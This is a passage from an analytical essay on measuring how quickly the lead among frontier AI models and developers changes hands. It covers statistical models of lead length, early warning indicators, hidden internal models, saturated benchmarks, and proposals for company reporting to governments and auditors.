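But the actual leads vary less in length than the constant-rate model predicts. Counting Claude Fable 5 as the seventeenth leader after GPT-4, sixteen leads had ended by 9 June 2026, and the longest lasted 98 days. Under the model, a quarter of leads should last longer than that, so the chance that none of sixteen would do so is 0.75^16, or about 1%. The average lead was 52 days, whereas the model implies 71 days if the median is seven weeks.

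The standard deviation, a measure of how much the leads vary, is about 24 days. In the constant-rate model it would equal the average. A model that divides each lead into five stages, each ending at a constant rate, fits better when the average total is set to 52 days. The stages are there only to make very short and very long leads rarer, and don't have to correspond to anything real. The table compares the two models.

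| Lead longer than | Constant rate: one lead | Constant rate: any of 17 | Five stages: one lead | Five stages: any of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weeks | 25% | 99% | 4% | 52% |
| 20 weeks | 14% | 92% | 0.3% | 4–5% |
| 26 weeks | 7.6% | 74% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 52 weeks | 0.6% | 9% | practically zero | practically zero |

If leads stay this regular, a five-month lead by one model would be a strong sign that turnover is slowing. But the five-stage model's smallest probabilities are too low to trust. GPT-4 led for 352 days, which should be practically impossible under that model. Either the market was different in 2023 or the five-stage model underestimates the chance of long leads, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

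A single long lead is also a poor way to detect a gradual slowdown, and averaging several leads works better. If nothing has changed, five consecutive leads should average more than about ten weeks only about one time in twenty. If leads had doubled in length, their average would very probably exceed that, but observing five of them would take about 17 months.

A more basic weakness of the test is that a company can replace its own model. OpenAI has often done so, and its release schedule probably explains part of the regularity. A company with no serious rivals could release a better model every seven weeks without ever triggering a warning.

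The same test can be applied to leading developers. From February 2024 to June 2026, there were eight periods in which one company held the lead, averaging 104 days. Their lengths varied much more than those of the models' leads, so it is reasonable to assume that the lead changes hands between companies at a constant rate. On that assumption, there is about a 21% chance that at least one of eight such periods lasts over a year, and about a 4% chance that at least one lasts over 18 months. One company would therefore have to lead for roughly a year and a half before its lead alone was good evidence that the lead had stopped changing hands.

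Anyone looking for a change of pace should also choose the date of the supposed change before looking at the data. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows why, using Anthropic's estimates of its own progress. Progress becomes 1.86 times as fast if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it is placed one release later, at Opus 4.6.

### Early signs and late ones

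Before a developer reaches the top of a ranking, it raises money, reserves compute, waits for the chips, runs experiments, and trains, tests and releases a model. A newcomer that can't rent enough compute today will be missing from the rankings a year or two from now, but until then the models already in training will keep replacing one another.

A rise in the leaders' share of compute should be an early sign that entry is getting harder, especially if the measure includes capacity they have reserved but don't yet use. The share of progress that comes from private discoveries should also change early, because those discoveries have to accumulate before they produce a large lead. The gap between internal and released models changes a little later. How far followers lag and how many developers are near the frontier change only after rivals have released disappointing models. The length of time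 a model stays in the lead probably changes last.

The order can be different when an existing developer drops out. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, matched the score that OpenAI's o3 had reached 84 days earlier. By April 2026, Grok 4.3 Beta was more than eight months behind the frontier. The following month, SpaceX agreed to rent a large part of xAI's compute to Anthropic. xAI's lag grew before it lost the compute, and may have partly caused that loss.

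A core method could become hard to replace long before anyone tries to replace it, so the delay would go unnoticed until a better method appeared. Researchers could look for it sooner by checking how much of a company's software, data and testing works only with the current architecture.

With eight indicators, false alarms are to be expected. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 34%. Two signs from different parts of the process, such as a rising compute share and a growing internal gap, would be more convincing than one alone. Follower lag and the number of developers near the frontier would be weaker evidence together, because both are measured using the same benchmark scores.

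### A close race can hide a growing lead

Suppose two companies start with equally capable models. Company A improves its internal models by 28 ECI points a year, and company B improves its own by 14. B releases everything it has, while A releases only enough to compete. After a year, the public ranking might show the lead changing seven times and the gap never exceeding two points, even though A's best internal model would be 14 points ahead of B's.

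A list of public leaders shows OpenAI ahead from April to June 2026, but Anthropic was probably ahead for part of that time with a model it hadn't released publicly. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April. Forecasting AI Futures estimates its score from a graph at about 161, roughly eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The best public model was then OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with about 158. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.29, on 23 April, and a model of Mythos's class became generally available in June. The two scales aren't identical, so the exact gap is uncertain.

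Including internal models can also change the apparent pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimated speed-up was about 1.7 times in an earlier company document and rose to 1.9 after METR added recent internal models.

Release dates may help outsiders tell whether a company is holding back better models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026, and their scores were only 0.3 points apart. Training a frontier model takes far longer than a day, so both companies must have had models ready. A company that could always answer a rival within days would probably have better models in reserve. But same-day releases can be coincidences, since three companies release models so often.

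Benchmarks with a low ceiling can also hide a lead. With a slope of 0.2 in the ECI's formula, a five-point ECI lead produces a 23-percentage-point gap in scores if the weaker model's ECI matches the benchmark's difficulty, but a gap of only three percentage points if the weaker model is already 15 points above it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions a test of reproducing research results where models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also finds that the abilities AI research needs are getting harder to measure.

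If the best models all score near the maximum on the available tests, a secure leader could appear to have close rivals. Turnover could also seem to stop, because no test could show that the newest model was better.

### Measuring feedback as well as capability

Sytsma advises governments to watch for the point at which economic feedback starts to widen gaps, not just for new AI abilities. He suggests tracking how fast deployment grows, how heavily the leader invests in hardware, and how much developers learn from deployment. He also wants governments to prepare responses now, because the time for useful action may be shorter than an ordinary policy cycle.

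Revenue is a rough measure of the first two. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026 when Todd wrote. That growth means more money for compute, but it doesn't by itself mean that the leader is pulling away. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. This difference first closed the gap between them. Now that Anthropic is ahead, the gap would widen if the difference continued.

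Sytsma's condition for gaps to widen is βρ > pq, but his three measures cover only one side of this inequality. The other side depends on how quickly followers catch up, so follower lag should be measured too.

Learning from deployment is the hardest of the three to measure, because a company would have to separate it from everything else that improved its models. It could compare models trained with and without data from customers, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

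### What companies should report

Chan and colleagues argue that AI companies should give governments and independent auditors standard figures, since companies use the most important systems internally first. These figures would include how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers, which would help estimate r, the returns to research effort. To detect an intelligence explosion as it begins, they would track AI's share of research contributions and how fast algorithms become more efficient. They also want reports on incidents, on how companies decide to use a model more widely internally, and on who oversees it.

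According to the paper, existing reporting laws either don't cover internal AI research well enough or don't specify what companies must report. It suggests that outside evaluators could test models before internal use or work inside the companies. It cites as precedents American nuclear regulators, who keep resident inspectors at power plants, and bank supervisors.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that would be fairly easy to collect, the share of research spending that goes to capital such as chips rather than to staff. That share should rise as AI takes over research. By mid-August 2026, the top tenth of agent users in OpenAI's research organisation were each using over $7,000 of AI a day at customer prices. If such a researcher cost $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day, AI would account for 64% of the combined cost.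 By November, some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its customer prices, so the true share is probably lower.

These proposals mainly concern whether AI research is accelerating. To learn whether turnover is slowing, governments would also need comparable figures from several companies, because every company could speed up without their ranking changing. The most useful additions would be the date each company first used a model internally, the date it released the model, and the model's score on a common set of tests.

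### What companies report today

Companies have started to publish more, though mostly by choice. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September report "unusually granular", and the company's November report added more on how researchers spend their time, what agents cost compared with staff, and how OpenAI's models score on its own version of the ECI. OpenAI also says the law should require companies to track their progress towards self-improving AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) thinks Google is starting to follow OpenAI's example and criticises Anthropic for publishing less.

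Naam used the new data to compare benchmark-based forecasts with the work AI does inside companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, ECI scores implied task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics object that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the internal figures too low. Still, the comparison is a good reason to check any apparent lead in ECI points against performance on real work.

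Figures that companies volunteer can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic said its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that each researcher's output therefore more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old, but others at METR disagree. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample and wording, and because people generally have difficulty judging how much AI helps them.

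Independent reviewers can get better evidence, but they may not get it in time. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned, which is more than twice the median lead.

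Even the basic comparison between companies is uncertain. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up was lower when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

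CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the available information as "patchy, voluntary" releases and recommends collecting it more systematically. Measuring the in-house share of progress partly means measuring what companies keep secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, the company has private knowledge its rivals would find useful, and publishing it would reduce the lead that outsiders want to measure.

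Companies could avoid this problem by giving auditors full figures immediately and publishing a summary later. A three-month delay would be tolerable at today's pace. If progress were ten times as fast, the summary would be badly out of date when it appeared, so only the auditors could give a warning.
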